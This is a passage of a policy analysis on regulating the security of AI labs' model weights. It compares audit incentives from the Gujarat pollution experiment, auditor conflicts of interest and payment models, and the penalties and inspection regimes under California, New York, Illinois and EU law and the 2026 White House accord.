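| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for dust, but re-checks found that 59 per cent did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement did not come from honest firms choosing the new system.

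Auditors hid roughly 65 per cent of violations under the old system and about 14 per cent under the new one. If the example lab's auditors hid failures at the same rates, the penalty needed to enforce the security standard would be about $356 million under the old system and $145 million under the new one.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and limiting their influence lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

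The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because they faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 50 per cent over. Honest reports made plants cleaner only where they were likely to bring severe penalties. A regulator that received honest audits of AI labs but responded with mild letters could expect little improvement in security.

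Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the reforms, because every plant in the treatment group received all of them. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests they helped, but the researchers had not randomised the timing of the bonuses. They tentatively estimated that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Two years may also be too short to tell whether the re-checkers would eventually collude with the auditors.

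### Allegations of fake security audits

In March 2026, an anonymous writer, deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the start-up Delve, which sold software that helped companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, of faking its customers' compliance with security standards. According to deepdelver, Delve fabricated evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and audit firms then approved them without real checks. These central claims remain allegations. Shnider (2026), in *Fraudulent GRC Allegations*, listed some details of the allegations, including notes of board meetings that never happened and identical risk assessments in nearly 500 reports. Shnider is an executive at Coalfire, which sells security assessments and so has a commercial interest in the matter.

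Delve disputed much of this. It replied that the templates were "starting points only" and that customers were responsible for finalising their own documents, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) reports that in early April Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, asked it to leave. By then Delve was also accused of copying another company's software, so its removal can't be taken as a judgment on the audits.

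Delve's explanation is plausible for repeated descriptions of standard controls. It would be less convincing for hundreds of identical risk assessments, since different companies face different risks. A customer who sees only one report cannot notice repetition, but an oversight body that held every report could find it with simple text-matching software.

This market shares several of the features that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. KPMG, a large audit firm, warns that auditors can lose their independence through business ties with the companies that supply SOC 2 software. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, a column for internal auditors, urged company boards to question cheap "audit mills". A fee too low to cover the necessary work is a useful warning sign, because a regulator can check the fee without knowing anything about the client's security. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points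 in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that companies that trusted flawed certificates may face legal liability.

### Adapting the experiment to a handful of labs

Re-checking audits is easier with so few labs. In Gujarat, the researchers re-checked only a fifth of readings, which saved money across hundreds of plants, but a regulator of five labs could repeat every audit. Even if a repeat cost as much as the original audit, $3 million, that would be little compared with the $296 million yearly benefit of getting the example lab to spend the right amount. The regulator would also notice immediately if a lab failed to submit an audit, whereas roughly 30 per cent of the Gujarat plants filed no report in a typical year.

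The table shows how re-checks and central payment work together for the example lab's auditor.

| Who chooses and pays the auditor | Share of audits re-checked | What the auditor gains by cheating | Cost of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | 10% | $15 million in future fees | $188 million |
| The lab | 100% | $15 million in future fees | $19 million |
| The regulator | 10% | $1.5 million in skipped work | $19 million |
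| The regulator | 100% | $1.5 million in skipped work | $1.9 million |

If the regulator chose and paid the auditor and re-checked every audit, the threat of withholding the $3 million fee would be enough to deter dishonest reports, and even a small nonprofit could bear that penalty.

Re-checking security is harder than re-checking pollution, because two honest teams can disagree about whether a lab's defences are adequate. If the second team wrongly contradicted an honest auditor 10 per cent of the time, the cost in the bottom row would rise to $2.1 million, still less than the fee. The greater danger is that both teams do little work and agree that they found nothing. Re-checks should therefore concentrate on facts, such as who had access to the weights on a given day or how many copies existed.

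The regulator could also plant a flaw and see whether the auditor finds it. Duflo and colleagues mention Rahman's theoretical contract, in which the person in charge secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. At an AI lab, one trusted manager might give an unauthorised account access to a decoy copy of the weights. Suppose a diligent auditor would find the account 90 per cent of the time and a lazy one 10 per cent. Withholding $1.9 million from an auditor who missed it would then make diligence worthwhile, and the regulator would not need a second audit. The method fails if the manager warns the auditor, so the regulator would need to vary both the flaw and the person who knows about it.

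A shortage of auditors is the most serious obstacle. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised organisations and government institutes that evaluate leading AI models had only a few hundred full-time staff in total, and most of them do not specialise in protecting model weights. There are more ordinary security testers, but they have less experience with threats specific to AI.

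Random assignment achieves less when only three firms are qualified. Each firm would expect to audit the same lab again soon, and the firm's staff might hope for jobs at the lab. The threat to disqualify a dishonest firm would also be less credible, since carrying it out would remove a third of the available auditors. The regulator could train more auditors before making the rules stricter, and bar the individuals responsible instead of the whole firm.

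Changing auditors often would also waste time, because a new team might need months to understand a lab's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such complicated settings. A fixed term of three years, which the lab could neither shorten nor extend, would let the auditor learn the systems without having to please the lab to keep the work.

Duflo and colleagues think a few prominent auditors would guard their reputations somewhat more carefully than the dozens of obscure ones in Gujarat, but they point to American finance as evidence that concentration isn't enough. They cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit-rating agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Credit rating is a concentrated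 market with sophisticated customers, so in these respects it resembles AI auditing more than pollution testing does.

### How much an honest auditor can rule out

Even an honest and diligent auditor can't report what it was unable to see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels measure the depth of the audit, not the quality of the lab's security, so a deep audit could establish with great confidence that a lab's security was very poor.

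| Level | Time and access | Problems it can detect | Problems it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; outside access to a model, some internal documents | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal records, sample logs, staff interviews | Negligence, basic failures of security controls | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
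| AAL-3 | Several years; full access, continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even by a well-resourced lab | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

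In January 2026, auditors could already work at AAL-1, and Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments came soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might gain from more auditing, but Brundage and colleagues are frank about how little the cheaper audits can detect.

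AAL-2 is probably not deep enough to enforce an effort standard by itself. An auditor at that level assumes that the lab is not deceiving it and that the systems it samples are typical of the rest. It would catch a lab that had become careless about granting access to its weights, but it might miss one that deliberately kept its riskiest systems out of the sample. The example lab has a motive to do this, because it stands to gain $93.5 million a year from underspending. AAL-3 fits the problem better. Even at $5 million a year, it would cost less than 2 per cent of the benefit of closing the spending gap, so the difficulty is making it work.

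An audit can also be accurate about what it covers but misleading about the lab as a whole. Brundage and colleagues describe a company that protects its public service carefully but leaves the storage for its weights exposed. Another company might guard its main model well but have a customised copy of the weights in a customer's data centre. An auditor concerned with theft should therefore start by accounting for every copy of the weights. The audit's conclusions should also expire when the facts behind them change, for example when the lab moves its weights to a new data centre, even if the next audit isn't due for months.

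### Who could pay instead of the lab

Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on its findings may still be tempted to please the lab in the hope of another contract. They list other possible sources of payment: insurers, a pool run by the regulator, business customers in sensitive industries, a levy on all the labs, or some combination. They don't recommend any one of these because evidence about how well they work is scarce.

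Insurers are attractive as auditors because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer cares only about the losses it covers. If it insured only the example lab's own $1 billion loss, it would want the lab to spend $43 million on security, which is what the lab would choose without insurance. If the policy also covered the $9 billion of harm to others, but paid for that harm only when someone proved the theft, the insurer would want the lab to spend about $86 million. Both figures are far below the public optimum of $180 million.

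Insurance-related auditing of AI is already developing. In *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, Bramwell (2026) reported in October that the American accountants' professional body had joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. The certification covers business risk, a narrower concern than the harm a stolen model could do to strangers.

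Business customers would pay an auditor to check that a lab keeps their own data safe, but not to check that it protects outsiders from the harm stolen model weights could cause.

A levy is the most promising option. Each lab would pay a fixed amount into a pool, and the regulator would use it to hire and assign auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The labs would still provide the money, but an auditor could not earn more by pleasing them. With five labs, $6 million from each would cover a $3 million audit of every lab and a full repeat each year. The pool would have to be hard for a hostile legislature or an unhappy industry to cut, or auditors might worry about offending the labs as a group.

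### Government inspectors and private auditors

Governments could avoid the conflict over fees by using their own inspectors, but those inspectors would still have other reasons to write false reports. Gujarat gives reason for caution, since the state turned to private auditors after its own inspections had disappointed. The private auditors then did badly too.

A job offer can corrupt an inspector as effectively as a fee. Suppose an official earns $200,000 a year and could earn $1 million at a lab, so that five years there would bring him an extra $4 million. If a lenient report raised his chance of an offer by 25 percentage points, it would be worth $1 million to him on average. With an 8 per cent chance of exposure, being caught would have to cost him $12.5 million to keep him honest, more than 60 years of his salary. Both officials and private auditors therefore need a waiting period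 before they can work for a lab they have inspected.

Waiting periods shrink an already small pool of experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that someone who has recently left a lab could do a narrow technical task on an audit but not lead it. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the lab, but only require the rest of the team to disclose theirs, because many experts in the field hold such shares. A government also has conflicts of interest, since it may want its country's labs to stay ahead of foreign rivals, or may depend on the labs' models.

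Private organisations are not clearly more skilled than government ones. They can usually pay more, but Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, making it much larger than METR or Apollo Research. Its American counterpart has far fewer resources. Private security testers see the defences of many more companies than officials do, so a good inspection team would probably need people from both government and the private sector.

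Secrecy is a reason to use government inspectors for the most sensitive work, because they can hold security clearances and see classified threat reports. Brundage and colleagues think government involvement is probably necessary at AAL-4. But every inspector is another person who could leak a lab's secrets, and an auditor's notes would show a thief where the lab's defences are weak. A firm that audits several labs could also pass commercial secrets between them. Auditors can reduce these risks by working on the lab's premises, using monitored computers and dividing the work so that few people see everything. If they divide it too finely, they are less likely to notice when defences that look good separately would fail together, so at least one lead auditor needs to see the whole system.

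The auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. It would be a nonprofit that could pay more than government salaries, and the government would approve its standards. It could repeat audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to make it harder for either industry to capture the body.

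The American board is only a partial model, because companies still choose and pay the auditors it oversees. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 law that created the board did not require it. An AI oversight body should have the power to assign auditors from the start, before audit firms have long-standing clients they want to keep.

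Auditors may also need protection from the labs. A small firm that published a critical report could face a lawsuit it couldn't afford, even if the report was accurate. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. The protection should not cover auditors who skipped the work, because the threat of liability gives them a reason to be careful.

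For the example lab, officials could choose and pay a private auditor, and a small government team could repeat the factual checks. The team would need far fewer people than a full inspectorate and could handle the classified information itself. Its members should change regularly, because someone who works beside the same auditor for years may become reluctant to expose him.

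## Comparing the rules now on the books with what the analysis requires

For the example lab, an effort standard with one honest inspection a year works if the penalty for failing is at least $125 million. The standard also has to reflect the harm to other people, and the inspector must not depend on the lab for future work. As of December 2026, no government's rules met all these conditions. American state laws let labs write their own security standards and cap penalties at a few million dollars. The European Union can impose large enough fines, but it has no schedule for inspecting labs. A voluntary accord between the White House and six companies promises outside audits, but it has no penalties and doesn't mention theft of model weights.

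### California's self-written frameworks

California's SB 53 places its main duties on large developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A lab with billions from investors but little revenue would escape these duties, even if thieves wanted its weights as much as those of a large developer.

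Each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the framework to cover how the lab protects "unreleased model weights" from insiders and outsiders. "Unreleased" most naturally includes the weights of any model that customers can use over the internet but not download. A lab might argue that the word covers only models not yet on sale, which would exclude its commercial models.

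The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, pointed out that the law doesn't specify which standards or methods a framework must contain, but binds a company to whatever it writes. The example lab could therefore comply by describing the $43 million of security it already buys and following that description, which would leave its yearly chance of theft at 6.3 per cent.

Under SB 53, the state's Attorney General can sue a lab for up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, makes false statements about compliance, fails to produce required documents or fails to report incidents. A theft doesn't trigger a penalty by itself, but a lab that neglects its promised controls can be penalised even if nothing is stolen. The law therefore penalises poor effort rather than bad luck, as the analysis recommends, but the lab decides how much effort is enough.

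A lab can also lower its standard later, but it must publish the new version of its framework and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. A change like Anthropic's in May 2025, which excluded all sophisticated insiders from its security standard, would probably have been lawful under this rule.

SB 53 doesn't require anyone to inspect a lab. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Even if 500 employees knew about the example lab's poor security, enforcing a standard through tips alone would require a penalty of about $294 million.

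The law bans retaliation against whistleblowers responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents, and it requires large developers to let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. If a lab punishes one of them, it has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so even without the report. But a researcher who sees colleagues copying weights to their laptops may not have one of these jobs, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

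### California's new rules for auditors

In September 2026, California enacted two laws about auditors of AI companies. The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these auditors may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not fees that depend on the result, and no developer has to hire one.

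A lab might still choose to be audited because SB 813 makes an audit relevant evidence if someone later sues over harm from an AI system. The audit isn't conclusive, so a lab that passed could lose. This is better than Ohio's limit on liability for companies that follow a security framework, because it leaves a lab that has passed with a reason to improve its security.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody outside the register may sell the audits it covers. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

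An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The official summary of the enacted version, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit. An auditor could therefore write a lenient report and apply to the lab as soon as the audit ends.

A register makes bad auditors easier to find and exclude, but it leaves the lab free to choose and pay its own auditor. Gujarat's auditors could lose their licences for false reports, yet they still hid roughly 65 per cent of violations when the firms they audited chose and paid them.

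### New York's amended law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an initial version in December 2025 and the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought the law closer to California's, partly by using the same $500 million revenue threshold.

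The amendments to New York's RAISE Act also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that a first violation will cost a lab at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

The December version also required a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendments probably removed that requirement, since California's law, on which they were modeled, has no such requirement. Transparency Coalition's October 2026 review, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, also omits New York. It names California, Illinois and Virginia, though Virginia has so far only ordered a study of how to license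 auditors.

New York's main advantage over California is that a regulator can add to the law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's authority to make and enforce rules as broad. The department already enforces cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers, so it has relevant experience. If its powers extend that far, it could specify what a lab's framework must contain on weight security. The labs would then no longer set the standard alone, although the $3 million limit would remain.

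### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois has gone further than any other state. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework from January 2028. The framework must include the same item on unreleased weights as California's. Developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply.

The Illinois General Assembly's text has several sensible protections. Neither the lab nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise and get access to all the material it reasonably needs. Its report must describe its methods and conflicts of interest, any material departures from the law's requirements, and the state of the lab's internal controls.

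But the lab still selects the auditor and can hire a different one next year. In the earlier example, an auditor who reported honestly therefore risked losing $15 million in future fees, even though the fee for each audit was fixed. Illinois doesn't require anyone to repeat audits, and it sets no minimum fee or number of hours. California's register may not open until 2029, so it may not help screen auditors in the first year of Illinois audits.

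An Illinois auditor also checks the lab mainly against the lab's own framework. If the example lab had promised $43 million of security and delivered it, an honest and competent auditor would report that it had complied.

The state may not see the part of the report about weight security. A lab has to publish the report and send it to officials within 30 days, but it may first redact whatever is necessary to protect its cybersecurity. The same redactions apply if officials ask for access. The lab has to keep an unredacted copy but need not hand it over. Redaction protects sensitive details from thieves, but vetted officials could read the full report on the lab's premises, an arrangement the law already allows a lab to require of its auditor.

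If the auditor finds that a lab broke its framework, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply to a lab that skips the audit. A lab that knows it has broken its framework might therefore find it cheaper to skip the audit than to pay for a thorough one.

Illinois will also divide the cost of administering the law among large developers. To turn this charge into the levy described earlier, the state would only have to add the cost of audits and assign the auditors itself.

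### The European Union's larger fines

The EU AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Act doesn't exempt companies with low revenue. Developers of these models must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure.

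The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter sets a goal for which attackers it intends to stop, and has to consider non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers it expects. It then adopts the Code's measures or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. Signatories also have to report the copying of weights, even if nobody is hurt.

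A lab in Europe therefore writes much of its own standard, as in California, but it can't set it as low as it likes. The Act requires adequate protection, so the European Commission could find that a lab had followed its framework and still broken the law. "Adequate" is vague, and a lab could reasonably argue about what it means, but public authorities and the courts make the final decision.

The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, so the lab neither chooses nor pays the inspector. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. These powers include restricting a model's access to the European market and fining its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine developers for intentional or negligent violations and for refusing to provide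 information or access.

European rules don't commit the Commission to inspecting labs. It may evaluate a model when a developer's documents leave it unsure about compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, but it doesn't have to visit every lab each year. A lab that sends convincing paperwork might never be inspected. In December 2026 these powers were only four months old, too new to show how often the Commission will use them.

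### Whether the White House accord covers weight theft

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on the safety of leading AI models. The accord calls for four layers of oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company would set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports.

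The accord doesn't mention theft of model weights. Its list of things to control, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), concerns what models can do and whether they behave as intended. It includes "cybersecurity" with biosecurity and chemical threats, as a field where models might be dangerous. The companies also promise to stop their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.

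A company could choose to include weight security, since the words "areas like" show that the list isn't complete. Some work on the listed areas would also protect the weights. For example, limiting outgoing connections to keep a model from reaching other people's computers also makes it harder for a thief to send out the weights. But an auditor could assess everything on the list without checking who can copy the weights.

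The accord originally had no dates. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the six companies agreed to hire external auditors, form internal monitoring teams and announce a timetable for technical controls, all by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, and each company aims to hold a board committee meeting by then. A company may therefore choose its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will use. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

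Under the accord, the auditors report to the board. This helps with a different hidden-action problem, because directors can't see for themselves whether managers and engineers follow the security rules. But directors answer mainly to shareholders. A board that considered only the company's own $1 billion loss would want the example lab to spend $43 million well, and would have no financial reason to raise the budget to $180 million.

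The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described its terms similarly. A company that ignored the accord might still lose favour with the government, which could cost a large contractor more than any fine in the state laws. But that threat applies most clearly to visible promises, such as hiring an auditor by a set date, and gives a lab much less reason to do expensive security work that officials won't see.

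Companies outside the accord matter too. Anthropic runs its models in data centres owned by Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but Amazon and Microsoft have not signed the accord.

Joining the accord doesn't excuse a company from state law. California and Illinois let developers comply by following federal rules instead, but only if those rules have equivalent requirements for reporting incidents and, in Illinois, for audits. The four layers include no duty to report incidents to the government.

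### The rules side by side

| Rules | Who sets the standard for protecting weights | Who inspects | Who chooses and pays the inspector | Largest penalty | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The lab | Nobody routinely | – | $1 million per violation | Breaking its own framework; false statements; missing documents or reports |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | They set none; they regulate auditors | A private auditor, if the lab wants one | The lab | The auditor loses its approval or registration | Misconduct by the auditor |
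| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The lab; the state may be able to add rules | State officials enforce the law; the yearly audit was probably dropped | The state | $1 million, then $3 million | Violating the Act |
| Illinois, SB 315 (framework and audits from 2028) | The lab | A private auditor, every year | The lab; pay can't depend on findings | $1 million, then $3 million | The same failures as in California, or skipping the audit |
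| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The law requires "adequate" protection; the lab proposes the details | The Commission or its experts, when they choose | The Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intentional or negligent violations; refusing information or access |
| White House accord | Nobody; it doesn't mention weight theft | An outside auditor | The lab | None | – |

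The table makes the coverage look better than it was in December 2026. New York's law had not taken effect, and Illinois's audits were more than a year away. No lab was yet legally required to let an outsider inspect its weight security every year.

Companies and governments also disagree about whom such rules should cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute, finds growing agreement on the broad outline of AI regulation but continuing disputes over definitions and scope. For example, American and European rules set different computing thresholds. A thief could exploit this difference by targeting a lab that has a valuable model but falls below the American thresholds.

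### What the penalties would do to the example lab

If the example lab has a turnover of $50 billion a year, the European limit of 3 per cent of turnover is $1.5 billion.

The table below shows the effect of each limit in two cases. In the first, the lab pays the maximum whenever someone proves a theft, as under a breach fine. In the second, it pays the maximum each time it fails an inspection. As earlier, a careless lab fails 80 per cent of inspections and a careful one fails 5 per cent. The state laws don't penalise theft itself, so the first case makes them look stricter than they are.

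| Maximum penalty | Extra yearly security spending if it is a breach fine | Inspections needed if it is a penalty for failing |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; first violation in New York and Illinois) | $6,300 | 125 a year |
| $3 million (later violations in New York and Illinois) | $19,000 | 42 a year |
| $30 million (later violations in New York before the amendments) | $190,000 | About 4 a year |
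| $1.5 billion (EU, for a $50 billion turnover) | $9 million | One every 12 years |

None of these limits would work as a breach fine. The lab would have about a 1.3 per cent chance each year of having to pay a $1 million fine, so the fine would cost it less than $13,000 a year on average. Even the European maximum would raise security spending only from $43 million to $52 million, against a target of $180 million. The yearly chance of theft would fall from 6.3 to 5.5 per cent, and society would get about 23 per cent of the possible benefit. The lab would need a turnover of $1.5 trillion for 3 per cent of it to equal the ideal breach fine of $45 billion.

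The European maximum fine of $1.5 billion is twelve times the $125 million penalty needed for failing an inspection when inspections are yearly. The Commission could fine the lab a tenth of the maximum, $150 million, and meeting the standard would still be cheaper for the lab than spending only $43 million on security. If the lab could instead cut its security in small steps, the required penalty would be about $164 million, still far below the maximum.

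The limit on penalties is also high enough to allow for the vagueness of "adequate" cybersecurity. If inspectors struggled to apply the word, so that a careless lab was only 10 percentage points more likely to fail than a careful one, yearly inspections would require a penalty of $935 million, which the Commission could still impose. The limit is too low mainly for smaller companies. A lab with the example's costs and failure rates would need a turnover of about $4.2 billion for the 3 per cent limit to reach $125 million.

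A $3 million penalty is far too small to make compliance worthwhile. With one inspection a year, a careless lab expects to pay $2.25 million more than a careful lab but saves $93.5 million by underspending. If the lab failed in New York, Illinois and California at once, the maximum for repeat violations would total $7 million, and it would still take 18 inspections a year to make underspending unprofitable. These figures assume honest auditors. If Illinois's auditors hid as many failures as Gujarat's did under the old system, the required yearly penalty would be $356 million.

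New York's original law came much closer to what the analysis requires. Its maximum penalty for repeat violations was $30 million, and earlier calculations put the required penalty at $31 million if inspectors visit every three months. Those inspections would have cost about $20 million a year, a reasonable price for closing a gap that costs society $296 million. The amended law cuts the maximum to $3 million, which is too low for quarterly inspections to work.

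The state limits apply to each violation, so the total could grow quickly if prosecutors persuaded a court to treat every missing control or every day of neglect as a separate one. At the maximum rate, it would take 43 violations in Illinois or 125 in California to reach $125 million. A lab that left a required control switched off for four months might reach that number if each day counted. But neither law says that each day of breaking a framework is a new violation, so a lab would have good grounds to argue that a single long lapse counts once. Illinois does set a daily penalty, but it is $1,000 and applies to failing to file a basic disclosure statement.

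Higher penalties alone wouldn't fix the state laws. Suppose Illinois raised its maximum penalty to $125 million and auditors were perfectly honest. The example lab could still write a framework that required $43 million of security. The lab would pass every audit and never pay the penalty. A lab that had promised $180 million might even lower its promise, because breaking it would now cost more.

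### Letting labs write their own standards

The case for letting labs write their own standards is that governments lack knowledge the labs have. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that regulating AI too early may lock in bad policies, but waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets the labs, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own protections and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check the labs' claims. This approach, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped shape the law.

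The argument is strong for weight security, because nobody can yet fit a breach function to data. A regulator who guessed wrong might order the example lab to spend $180 million when $92 million would be best, or demand an expensive isolated network when the lab knows its real weakness is a forgotten server. Published frameworks would at least let officials compare what several labs consider sensible before choosing a rule for all of them.

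A lab can also update its framework faster than a legislature can amend a law. In a document on complying with SB 53, Anthropic argues for "flexible, lightweight requirements" that can change as agreement on best practice develops. Anthropic has an obvious interest in light requirements, but they do need to be flexible, because labs learn to pass a fixed test.

The case against letting labs write their own security standards starts from their incentives. The example lab saves $93.5 million a year by underspending, and it would gain the same amount by writing a weak standard. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that the labs' expertise should inform federal rules but argues that companies that might gain from weak oversight shouldn't write them. It adds that developers have retreated from safety commitments over the past year.

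A government's mistakes would probably do less harm than the labs' bias. If a government ordered $180 million of security spending when $92 million would be best, society would still be about $66 million a year better off than under the lab's own choice. But if the external loss in the original example were below about $2.2 billion, the lab's self-written standard would do less harm than the government's mistake.

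Self-written standards also discourage precise promises. If an engineer copies a model's weights to a 21st machine, a lab that promised to keep them on 20 has broken its framework, while a lab that promised "appropriate access controls" probably hasn't. The first promise is much more useful to an inspector, but it carries a greater risk of penalties under SB 53. California could reduce this problem by requiring labs to answer the same specific questions about weight security in their frameworks.

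Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 should not be the last step in American AI governance and that California needs a stronger system for evaluating AI. After working on the report, one writer moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser to OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the subject. The report's case for flexibility depends on verification, not on trusting the labs' motives, but SB 53 does not require any agency to carry out inspections.

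Competition gives even a conscientious lab a reason to want an outside standard. Anthropic, for example, says it can't commit to SL4 unilaterally. Under SB 53, it would risk a penalty if it put SL4 in its framework and fell short, while a rival that promised less would not face that risk. A law that required SL4 of every leading lab would remove this disadvantage, at least among the companies it covered.

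Regulators could set the required level of safety and still let labs choose their methods. ARI (2026) proposes that federal law hold each developer's published framework to minimum standards, with independent checks on compliance. For weight security, the law could name the attackers a lab must be able to stop, and the lab could explain how it would stop them. An auditor would then test the explanation against a goal the lab couldn't lower. If the lab found a cheaper way to meet that goal than the regulator expected, it could keep the savings.
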